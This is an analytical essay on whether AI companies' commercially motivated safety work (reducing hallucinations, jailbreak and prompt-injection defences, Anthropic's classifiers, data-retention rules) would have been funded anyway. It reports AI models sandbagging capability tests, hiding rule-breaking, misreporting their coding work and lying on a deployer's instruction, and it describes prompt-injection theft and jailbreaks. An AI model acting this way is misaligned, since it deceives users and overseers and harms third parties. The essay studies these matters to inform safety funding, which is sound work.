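# Commercially motivated AI safety work and the question of whether it would have been funded anyway

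## What it means to say that safety work would have been funded anyway

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. It includes stopping a shop's chatbot from insulting customers as well as researching whether a far more capable future system could escape human control. Less of this work now happens in universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how AI companies do a growing part of it, along with non-profits that have more money than a university lab and can move faster.

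AI companies that do safety research also sell the systems they study, and much of what they call safety work makes those systems easier to sell. Some people who follow the field would count all of this work as investment in safety, while others would credit a company only for the work it would not have done for profit alone.

Suppose a bank wants to staff its help line with a large language model, an AI system that answers questions in ordinary prose. During a trial, the model tells a customer about an early-repayment fee that does not exist. The bank refuses to sign until this stops, so the developer assigns a team to fix it. Another team at the developer is studying whether a future model might behave well when its makers are watching and deceive them when they are not. No customer has asked for that study. It may find nothing, and any findings would also benefit rival developers and many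 people who have never bought a model. Both teams say they work on safety, but a company that cared only about money would certainly pay for the bank's fix and would probably postpone the deception study.

The bank's fix is commercially motivated safety work, meaning safety work that a developer interested only in profit would pay for because it wins customers or avoids lawsuits, regulation or scandal. The baseline is all the safety work such a developer would do, and work beyond it, like the deception study, is additional safety work. Under the counterfactual criterion, safety work gets credit only to the extent that it would not have happened anyway, so anyone who applies the criterion subtracts the baseline and counts what is left. The developer in these definitions is hypothetical, so the classification doesn't depend on anyone's actual motives. An engineer may fix the bank's problem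 out of concern for the people who ring the help line, but the work is still commercially motivated in this sense because a company interested only in profit would have paid for it too.

### Where the baseline comes from

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) calculates a baseline for a simplified market in which one model provider serves several competing firms. In its running example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer relations. If a customer asks about cancelling a booking and the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers. The agencies will therefore train the model further on their own data or pay the provider to make it safer. The paper models an agency's cost per unit of sales as a + b/N^β, where N is the effective amount of safety training data, b is how much the agency stands to lose from a poorly trained model, and β is how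 quickly more data helps. Each agency adds data until the next batch costs more than it saves.

In the main version of the model, the provider suffers no reputational harm. It invests in safety because agencies will pay a higher fee for access to a safer AI model. Since the fee is bargained over, the provider receives only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies, so it may invest less than would maximise even the industry's own profits. Markets don't always underinvest in safety, though. Competing agencies generally spend more on it than would maximise their joint profit, because a safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and lets it take business from its rivals.

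If a regulator sets a minimum safety level for the agencies' models that is below what the agencies would choose anyway, investment does not change. If the regulator raises the fines for accidents, b rises and the agencies choose more safety without being ordered to. The amount of safety work that would be funded anyway therefore depends on a country's laws as well as on what customers want. However, Tsoy's model covers only everyday errors, not catastrophic risks, and its main measure of welfare omits the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. It is therefore a fair guide to the bank's fix but does not apply to the deception study.

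Companies can spend too little on safety because of externalities, which are harms or benefits that fall on people outside a sale and that neither seller nor buyer fully takes into account. For example, if a criminal uses a model to defraud someone, the victim had no part in the contract between the criminal and the company. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey of the evidence, compares many potential harms from AI to the externalities of pollution and tobacco. It adds that companies have a further reason to spend too little because the harms are uncertain while the cost of preventing them is immediate. Direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking at the time, so the argument rested on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

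Rough arithmetic can suggest how far apart the private and social levels of safety spending might be. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people will pay to avoid dying. On the usual figures, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 a person, more than a year's output per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5 per cent of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. In most versions of the full model, at least 1 per cent of GDP is worth spending, even with no weight on future generations. A developer cannot charge the public for this reduction in risk, so it has little commercial reason to spend on that scale.

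### Motive, effect and counterfactual

Arguments about commercial safety work often confuse three tests. The motive test concerns why someone did the work, the effect test whether it reduces risk, and the counterfactual test whether it would have happened anyway. The bank's fix fails the counterfactual test, and also the motive test if selfish reasons count as failing, but it may well spare thousands of customers a false answer. A founder who pays for the deception study out of vanity, over the finance department's objections, has a poor motive, but the study would not have happened otherwise. If nobody learns anything from it, the study fails the effect test.

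In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), the AI researcher Andrew Critch rated ten fields on how much they help to prevent AI risks on the scale of human extinction. He separately rated how neglected they were, which bears on whether the work would have been funded anyway. Critch describes the scores as subjective. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, got 8 out of 10 for helpfulness, but Critch expected its neglect score to fall from 6 in 2020 to 2 by 2030. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it is to be an agent, got only 3 for helpfulness, and he expected its neglect score to fall only from 8 to 7. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions got 1 for helpfulness, and he expected its neglect score to fall from 3 to 1 because companies cannot release products without it.

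That low mark for helpfulness rests on Critch's view that progress in robustness mostly brings release dates forward. If a company releases a system once its reliability reaches some level, a better method gets it there sooner, but the system is no more reliable at release. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, disputed this in the comments. He thought it more plausible that companies weigh several qualities together. If they release when reliability and speed add up to some threshold, for example, a gain in reliability means the public gets a system that is more reliable and somewhat slower. Critch replied that reliability matters so much more than other factors in these decisions that one can roughly treat it as the only one.

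The bank in the example behaves as Critch supposes, because it signs once the model meets a fixed standard, and a better method only makes it sign sooner. A buyer who would have accepted a model that occasionally invents a fee, provided it was fast enough, would behave as Christiano supposes. Whether commercial safety work reduces risk at all or only speeds up sales depends on which kind of buyer is more common, which is an empirical question.

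### Who needs the answer, and for what

The criterion is most clearly useful to a donor choosing what to fund. If the bank's business will pay for the fix, a grant for the same fix buys nothing new, and some critics argue that it only displaces the company's own spending. *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a version of this argument about interpretability. Customers do not want a black box, so companies would have had reason to study the insides of their models anyway, and donors might have achieved more by sticking to malaria nets and animal welfare. But a donor needs to know what will happen without the grant for any reason, not only a commercial one. If a lab already pays for the deception study out of conviction, the study is additional work by the lab, but a donor still has no reason to fund it a second time.

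For an observer adding up the share of a lab's resources that goes to safety, what to count depends on the aim. To judge how much harm the lab's products will do, the observer should count all the safety work that is effective, including the bank's fix. To judge how much the lab spends on dangers that its customers ignore, the observer should subtract the safety work that a lab seeking only profit would have done, but accounts don't record that amount.

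Motive and sacrifice do matter when judging whether a lab deserves praise. People do not usually praise a car maker for fitting brakes, though they would blame one that left them out, and baseline safety work seems similar. But real companies are hasty and sometimes misjudge their own interests, so a lab can easily do less than the baseline. Work that a perfectly shrewd company would have done anyway may have needed somebody to fight for it at a real one, which counts in the developers' favour.

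### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how far the verdicts can diverge. Let x be a developer's spending on safety, and let the harm it avoids be 100·ln(1+x), in the same units. Further spending then avoids harm at a rate of 100/(1+x) per unit, so returns diminish as x grows.

Society would want spending to continue until the rate falls to 1, where one more unit spent avoids one unit of harm. Setting 100/(1+x) = 1 gives x = 99. Suppose the developer bears a tenth of the harm, through lost customers and lawsuits, and outsiders bear the rest. The developer then saves 10/(1+x) per unit of further spending, so it stops where 10/(1+x) = 1, which gives a baseline of x = 9. A lab that spends 12 has done 3 units of additional work.

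| Spending | Harm avoided | Who would pay for it |
|---|---|---|
| The first 9 units | about 230 | any profit-seeking developer |
| The next 3 units | about 26 | this lab |
| The 87 units after that | about 204 | nobody, though society would gain |

The lab's safety programme avoids about 256 units of harm, but nine-tenths of that comes from work that any profit-seeking rival would have done, so the counterfactual criterion credits the lab with only 26. Both figures are correct, and which one to use depends on the decision. A regulator deciding whether to let the lab stop its commercial safety work should use the full 256, while a donor comparing the lab with a purely commercial rival should use 26.

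The 3 additional units each avoid about 9 units of harm, compared with about 26 for each earlier one. At a cost of 1 each, they are still well worth funding for society. Because the lab bears a tenth of all harm, they save it about 2.6, which reduces its sacrifice from 3 to roughly 0.4. Someone who praises in proportion to sacrifice would therefore give the lab very little praise, even though the additional units leave the public better off by more than 20.

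### Early statements, and the case for a discount

The criterion took shape among donors and researchers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. They favour neglected problems, because the next dollar usually achieves more where few others are spending, so they needed to count how much work on AI safety already existed. *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (Leech, 2020) quotes several of these counts. Seb Farquhar's, from 2018, came to $9.09 million. It excluded, according to a footnote, people who worked on such things as verification, auditing and transparency "for other reasons". But motive hardly matters here, because a donor who asks how crowded a field is should count everyone whose results will be useful, whatever their reasons for doing the work.

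Gavin Leech proposed counting neighbouring work at a discount instead of excluding it. Leech put the number of academics working on AI at between 84,000 and 103,000, then estimated what share of their research is relevant to controlling very advanced systems. That share includes short-term safety research that also bears on the long-term problem. It also includes capabilities work, which makes models able to do more, so far as it overlaps with short-term safety and through that with the long-term problem. Leech treated each unit of this neighbouring work as 80 per cent less effective than a unit aimed directly at the long-term problem. Even so, the academic contribution came out on the same order as that of the dedicated researchers. One roundup that Leech cites listed only about 110 dedicated researchers who had published in 2019. At a fifth of the value each, 550 academics would match them,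 or about one in 150 of the lower estimate.

Applying the same discount to the lab in the worked example reduces its 9 baseline units to 1.8 and its whole programme to 4.8, between the 3 units counted under the strict criterion and the 12 on its books. But the discount reflects how relevant the work is to the worst dangers, and would be the same whether or not the work would have happened anyway.

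Critics in the comments mostly accepted the idea of a discount but disputed its size. One estimated that dedicated researchers did about 70 per cent of the work, weighted by value, which implies a much steeper discount, and thought that people trying to do something else would rarely solve the core problems. Another pointed out that universities employ many zoologists, but nobody concludes from this that animal welfare is well funded. Leech conceded the main weakness, which is that if short-term and long-term safety are really separate problems, work on one is almost irrelevant to the other, and a discount of nearly 100 per cent amounts to excluding it.

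Later in 2020, Critch gave a reason to think that the two do differ. The post divides the unwanted side effects of AI into accidents, where a system fails the people it is working for, and externalities, where it harms others. Companies have a commercial incentive to prevent accidents, but much less to prevent externalities, and least of all when the harm arises from several systems interacting and legal responsibility is hard to assign. *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, a more recent post, makes a similar distinction and adds that work on improving today's products gives quick, publishable results, which makes it easier for funders to judge as well as more profitable for companies. Donors may therefore drift towards the projects that least need their money.

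In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) turned the criterion into advice that safety research should improve safety by more than would have happened by default. Their default is the safety that comes with general progress in AI, which overlaps with what a profit-seeker would pay for but is not the same. Image classifiers, for instance, tend to get better at noticing unfamiliar inputs as they get more accurate, so a method counts as a safety gain only if it beats that trend. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both the gain in safety and any gain in general ability. They warn that two popular safety goals can fail this test. Training a model on what users prefer can amount to making it smarter, because users prefer smarter models, and making a model more truthful can just mean making it more accurate. They advise researchers who want a clear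 gain in safety to work on honesty and calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right.

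## Reducing hallucinations: work that customers ask for, up to a point

The early-repayment fee that the bank's model made up is a hallucination, a false statement that a model presents as fact. Reducing hallucinations is probably the safety work most likely to be funded anyway, because the errors cost paying customers money and those customers can usually tell which product made them.

### Who wants fewer false answers

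Lawyers have had the most public trouble with hallucinations. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by June 2026 a public tracker had counted 1,598 American court cases in which someone had cited material made up by an AI, about eight times the figure a year earlier. One court imposed more than $110,000 in sanctions on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations.

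Hallucinations have also harmed consulting firms. *AI幻覺問題真的解決了嗎* (張, 2026) recounts how Deloitte's Australian firm had to refund fees for a government report in which OpenAI's GPT-4o had invented court judgments and academic references. KPMG took down a report on AI agents after GPTZero, a company that detects machine-written text, found that only 5 of its 45 citations pointed correctly to a source. EY withdrew a report over similar faults. Insurers have begun to cover financial losses from hallucinations.

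In these cases the consequences fell on the professionals who trusted the model, not on the developer. The developer is affected later, when professionals decide what to buy, much as the travel agencies in Tsoy's market pay more for a safer chatbot. Developers therefore advertise their progress on hallucination. When Google revealed its Gemini 4 Carbon model in November 2026, Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, put the model's low hallucination rate in the headline, beside its narrow win over a rival from Anthropic. Anthropic had described hallucination as "markedly improved" in its report on Claude Sonnet 5 that summer.

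Buyers can check such claims against Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) on factual recall. The evaluation company also worked with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, on a more strictly scored test of legal tasks. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit on that test, even if it meets every other requirement.

### Why models guess

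Hallucinations persist even though many customers complain about them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traced them to two stages of training. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the text in a huge collection. It soon learns to spell, because spelling follows patterns, but it can't work out a birthday that is missing from the collection. Kalai and colleagues compare producing true statements with the easier task of sorting statements into valid and invalid, when half are valid and half are random errors. They prove that a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate at sorting, provided that there are far more wrong answers than right ones and that the model's probabilities match its training text reasonably well. This sets a rough minimum error rate for facts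 that follow no pattern. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the collection appear there only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong, even if the collection contains no mistakes.

The second stage is further training, in which developers try to remove such errors. The mathematics allows them to teach a model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks discourage this by giving one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers choose training methods and finished models partly by these scores, so they unintentionally select for guessing.

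Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. The instruction tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p − (1−p) · t/(1−t)

This is zero when p equals t, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 (the 2025 paper prints 2 by mistake). A model that is 80 per cent sure has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 per cent, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should abstain. Setting t = 0.9 raises the penalty to 9, and t = 0 gives the usual benchmark, on which a guess can never lower the score.

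OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last three columns below apply different penalties to OpenAI's percentages.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
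| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores two percentage points higher on accuracy, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Deducting 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. With a deduction of 3 points, a program that always replied "I don't know" would outscore both models, although neither model was told about a penalty, so neither had an incentive to abstain.

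*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the research, includes an experiment on whether accuracy scores could discourage developers from adopting a working fix. The researchers had four leading models answer each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions twice, then had each model judge whether its two answers agreed. The first answer was kept if they agreed, and the model abstained if they did not. This reduced the number of wrong answers for all four models, but it also reduced the number of right ones, so a developer who went by accuracy would have rejected it.

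A bank that wants truthful answers but picks its model from a table of accuracy scores is therefore asking for the wrong thing. This makes the baseline lower than it would be if the bank asked for what it wants, even without externalities. A donor could raise the baseline across the industry by paying for better tests, which would be a good use of money if nobody else were doing it. But the market has already supplied some of these tests. The headline score on AA-Omniscience, for example, subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which is the rule Kalai and colleagues proposed, with t set at 0.5.

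### Whether buyers will pay for "I don't know"

Better tests will change little if customers prefer confident answers, and many users of consumer chatbots probably do. Someone who asks which year a film came out wants a year, seldom checks it, and may take "I don't know" as a sign of a poor product. A user who put the SimpleQA questions to both of OpenAI's models would see one decline more than half of them and the other answer nearly all. Caution can also take more computing power. The double-checking method in the 2026 experiment runs the model three times instead of once, and a developer that charges a flat subscription, or nothing, cannot pass the extra cost on to users.

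The point about cost is the weaker of the two. OpenAI argues that judging how reliable a model's answers are takes much less computation than making them accurate. A small model with no knowledge of Māori, for instance, can decline a question in that language. If that is right, developers could afford to make their models more cautious, and they hold back because customers want answers. Some customers have even welcomed hallucinations. Shane Orlick, the president of Jasper, which sells AI writing tools to marketing firms, told Fortune (2023) that they were "an added bonus" because they gave clients ideas they would never have had.

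Business buyers with more at stake want something different. Under the scoring rule, if a wrong answer does L times as much harm as a right one does good, a buyer should want the model to answer only when its confidence is above L/(1+L). For a marketing firm looking for ideas, L is close to zero and the model may as well guess every time. If one invented case does a law firm 99 times as much harm as a real one does good, the firm should want no answer below 99 per cent confidence. Newsrooms also have their own needs, and CJR's *Journalists need their own benchmark tests for AI tools* (2025) criticises the AI companies' tests for not measuring what matters to journalists.

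One model could serve all these buyers if it adjusted its caution to a stated threshold, as Kalai and colleagues propose. But a developer could then sell law firms a model that abstains when unsure and leave the consumer product guessing by default. Profit would fund the development of calibration, but perhaps not its use for customers who never asked for it.

Business demand for reducing hallucinations may also weaken as models improve. The linguist Emily Bender predicted in the Fortune article that the remaining errors would tend to be obscure and harder for readers to notice, and customers do not complain about errors they miss. 張 cites an analysis by the company ChatSee.ai of more than 10,000 failures of AI in businesses. Fewer than 10 per cent were hallucinations, while 31.1 per cent were breakdowns in carrying out tasks and in escalating problems. A manager who saw those figures would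 probably put money into fixing the breakdowns first, although the analysis could include only failures that somebody had noticed.

### Measured rates in late 2026

Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer, instead of giving a partial one or declining. A rate of 4 per cent therefore does not mean that 4 per cent of all answers are false. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent.

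Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, with 68 per cent of answers right, but its net score (right answers minus wrong ones) was only 46. It must have answered about 22 per cent of all questions wrongly, or roughly two-thirds of those it did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, which together with its hallucination rate implies that it got about 59 per cent right and 5 per cent wrong. Anthropic's model is the better choice for a buyer who cares only about right answers, but Google's is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good.

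These scores have risen quickly. In November 2025 the leading models scored only slightly above zero, according to Artificial Analysis (2025), so they gave barely more right answers than wrong ones. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 54 understates the improvement.

Some developers have nonetheless kept releasing models that guess. In spring 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in Artificial Analysis's tables, at 57 per cent, with a net score of 20. That implies it gave a wrong answer, instead of abstaining, on about 86 per cent of the questions it did not get right, more than half a year after OpenAI had published its account of why models guess. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) quotes rates from the same benchmark that June of 94 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 48 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and 28 per cent for GLM-5.2, a smaller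 model with freely downloadable weights. *Behold Mythos!* points out that Fable 5 ranked first for recall but fifteenth for avoiding hallucination when it came out. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than the previous version and gave more right answers and more wrong ones, for a slightly lower net score.

Google's results show that a developer can build a leading model that usually declines when it does not know. Several of its rivals did not do so, which fits the view that accuracy sells at least as well as restraint. They may also have expected customers to let the model look things up, which a test of recall does not allow. But search does not eliminate hallucinations. 張 mentions a February 2026 study in which the best model still had an average hallucination rate of 30.2 per cent with web search on.

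Developers have made the most progress on invented citations, the error that got lawyers into trouble in court. Stanford researchers who tracked the known weaknesses of language models found that the newest models almost never invent references, according to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*. Nearly half of the weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but the models' tendency to agree with their users had grown. The number of court cases may have kept rising because many more lawyers now use AI, some of them with older or cheaper models. Still, this progress is on about the easiest hallucination to catch, since anyone can look up whether a cited case exists.

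### Inventing facts and misreporting them

The bank's model invented a fee because it didn't have the correct one. Suppose instead that it had the correct list of fees but quoted a different figure because its training had rewarded it for closing sales. The customer would hear the same false statement, but it would be deception rather than a mistake, in the sense that the model would have reason to believe the statement was false.

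A confident guess falls somewhere between the two. A model that states a birthday as fact with only 20 per cent confidence in it may have no better candidate, so it is not hiding the true date, but it overstates its confidence. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists calibration as a part of honesty, alongside asserting only what one believes and not creating false impressions.

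A tester can find an error by comparing the answer with the facts, but finding deception also requires evidence of what the model believes. MASK, one of the tests in Anthropic's report, looks for this evidence by asking a question neutrally and then asking it again under pressure to say something else. An ignorant model can pass by sticking to its mistaken answer, while a very knowledgeable one can fail by changing its answer under pressure. Hendrycks and Mazeika preferred honesty to accuracy as a goal for safety research because honesty is separate from knowledge in this way.

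Customers sometimes pay for honesty as well as accuracy, even though they cannot check what a model believes the way they can check a citation. A programmer who is told that a program works, and then watches it crash, has good reason to switch to a more honest product. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, reports that models gave dishonest summaries of their own coding work at rates of 65.2 per cent for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 4.6 per cent for Fable 5. A company interested only in profit would pay to stop this kind of deception, so the work belongs in the baseline of safety work that would have been funded anyway.

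Customers sometimes want a model to deceive people. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than its other recent models. It more often followed system prompts (the deployer's standing instructions) to assert claims it knew to be false, when it judged the harm to be low. A shop might, for example, instruct its chatbot to tell every visitor, falsely, that a discount ends tonight. The shop pays the developer and profits from the lie, while the harm falls on the shopper, who has no contract with the developer. This is an externality, and only consumer law or the fear of scandal gives the developer a commercial reason to make the model refuse.

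Other deceptions are invisible to customers. A model might perform below its real ability when its developer tests it for dangerous skills, or complete a task well but leave out of its report that it broke a rule along the way. Because the customer receives good work and sees no problem, sales would fund little research on finding out what a model believes, or on training it to report its beliefs when nobody can check, until something went publicly wrong. A donor who wants to add to what the market provides has a much better case for funding this research than for paying to remove the last invented citations.

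## Resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection: whom the safeguard protects

Suppose the bank's model now quotes the right fees, so the bank lets it read customers' emails and arrange payments. A fraudster could send an email with hidden instructions, and the model might follow them and send him money. This is prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page make a model act against its user. The bank could also face a jailbreak, an input a user gives a model to get it to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Somebody might use the help-line chat to get the model's advice on making a nerve agent.

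Defences against both attacks make a model harder to manipulate, and a developer can fairly call them all safety work. But the bank would pay for protection against the fraudster and has much less reason to pay for it against the would-be poisoner.

### Who loses when a defence fails

A successful prompt injection costs the bank money, and the bank then has to answer to its account holders, so its security staff will ask about prompt injection before they sign a contract. The developer can train the model to treat text in documents as information rather than instructions, screen incoming documents, and require a person's approval before the model pays anyone. These measures all belong in the baseline for the same reason as the invented fee. Some of the harm can reach outsiders, for example if a hijacked assistant sends fraudulent messages to everyone in its owner's address book. But the owner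 wants to prevent that too, so work done for the customer also gives outsiders much of the protection they need.

A successful jailbreak may not harm the bank. The person who asked for the advice got it, and any victims are probably strangers to both the bank and the developer. The bank is more likely to notice the safeguard than the lack of one, because the safeguard sometimes refuses an innocent question, slows an answer or raises the bank's bill. The bank would be embarrassed if a newspaper printed its chatbot's advice on nerve agents, but a firm that uses a model only internally, to write software, has less reason to worry about that.

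A buyer who compares two models on price and usefulness might prefer the one with weaker safeguards against misuse. A developer interested only in profit would pay for these safeguards only if someone other than the buyer made misuse expensive for it.

### How classifiers screen a conversation

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on the drawbacks of such a safeguard. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes adding two models, called classifiers, to guard Anthropic's Claude model. The input classifier checks the user's message, and the output classifier checks the answer as Claude writes it. After each token (a word or part of a word), the output classifier estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate passes a set threshold.

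To train the classifiers, the researchers first wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, which the researchers translated and reworded to produce more. Without the permitted examples, a classifier tends to refuse too many innocent questions. If a new danger appears, the developer can add it to the list and retrain the classifiers.

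Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack the first version, and about 183 took an active part. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would work on all ten of their questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 4,720 hours of attempts, nobody had submitted a strategy that drew out at least half as much detail as an unguarded model would give on all ten questions. However, this prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would have made it almost impossible to sell.

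The researchers concentrated on universal jailbreaks because an amateur trying to make a weapon needs reliable help at every step. The most successful tester got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had a 60 per cent chance of a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. Sharma and colleagues present this kind of calculation only as an illustration. It probably overstates the safeguard's strength, since a real attacker could retry a failed step or look up the missing answer elsewhere.

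For commercial use, the team trained cheaper classifiers to block information on chemical weapons and tested them on automatically generated attacks. The attack success rate fell from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the computing cost of running the model. Human testers had not tried to break this version, so the evidence for its strength was weaker than for the prototype's.

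### The cheaper system of 2026

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a redesign. The older system's output classifier checked the answer without the question, so it could miss answers that look harmless until one knows what the user asked. The team replaced both classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the question and answer together. This was harder to fool but cost 50 per cent more to run.

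They reduced the computation needed by screening in two stages. In the final design, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no computation. Only exchanges the probe marks as suspicious, about 5.5 per cent of traffic, go to a separate classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The developer can set the probe to be very sensitive because a false alarm leads to a little extra computation rather than a refusal.

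| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Sharma and colleagues found that their system added 23.7 per cent to running costs. If the same was true of the older system, the final one adds about 0.8 per cent. In a month-long trial on live traffic, the final system flagged one request in 2,000.

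The evidence that the new system is stronger is less solid than the evidence that it is cheaper. At the older system's rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. They found one, but even if the new system were no stronger, they would find one or none about 12 per cent of the time by chance. No tester found a universal jailbreak of the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of the two-stage system without a probe, with substantial effort and automated tools. The safeguards evidently make misuse much harder work, but a determined expert may still get through.

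### What legitimate users notice

One refusal in 2,000 requests is a low average, but refusals are not spread evenly. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase for questions about chemistry, so the safeguard may refuse a chemist every week without ever refusing a novelist.

Biologists have a similar problem. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three of Anthropic's models screened biological sequences, some toxins and some harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 83 per cent of the toxins, but also 38 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 76 per cent of the toxins and only 7 per cent of the harmless sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the sequences.

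A biology company would gladly pay for Opus's behaviour over Sonnet's, because Opus gives far fewer pointless refusals. But the company might be just as happy with Haiku, which would screen whatever it was given. Customers can therefore pay for a more precise safeguard without giving the developer any reason to have one in the first place.

Refusals became a bigger issue when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Fable 5 shares an underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to selected users, but has extra safeguards that allowed the company to sell it to the public. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, these safeguards can block questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and pass them to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in under 5 per cent of sessions. That ceiling is a hundred times the 0.05 per cent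 in the classifier trial, although a session can contain many requests and the trial did not cover cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers often ask the same questions.

At first Anthropic also obscured when it was applying the safeguards, which upset AI researchers, according to Fortune (2026). A user who can't tell when they apply has paid for one model and may be getting answers from another, in order to protect strangers.

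Fable's safeguards benefit Anthropic commercially because they let it sell a model it would otherwise have kept restricted. But that benefit exists only because the company was unwilling to sell the model without them. A developer interested only in profit might have released the model without safeguards and saved the expense, unless it expected governments or courts to object.

### The dispute over stored data

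A classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss an attack spread over many. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with little supervision) delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Each request in such an operation may look innocent, so a developer has to keep records and compare them to see the pattern.

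Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* set out a rule to make this possible. From 9 June 2026, the company would keep everything users sent to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the models' replies, for 30 days. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations. The rule affected organisations with "zero data retention" agreements, under which Anthropic stored nothing. Staff could open a conversation only if the system had flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer had asked in writing. Each access went into a log that reviewers could not alter.

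Many businesses disliked the rule anyway. Runtime's *Anthropic's Fable a cautionary tale* pointed out that stored data can leak, whatever the company's policies, and cited a report in The Verge that Microsoft had immediately restricted its employees' access to Fable 5. The rule was harder still for regulated firms. A bank that lets a new supplier hold its data may have to notify its customers and rewrite contracts, and the law may restrict who can read privileged legal papers or reports on drug safety. The customer therefore bore the whole risk of a leak, even though much of the benefit went to other people.

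In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described a more attractive alternative that OpenAI, a competitor, was testing with early customers. It would look for patterns of misuse across related interactions and send OpenAI a narrowly defined warning without revealing the conversations. Customers could keep the data on infrastructure they controlled.

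Anthropic announced its own solution on 1 September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says that it designed the scheme with more than 100 customers and that its discussions included every US bank that regulators class as globally systemically important. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) described the announcement as a retreat after pushback from businesses. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that a public beta followed in late November.

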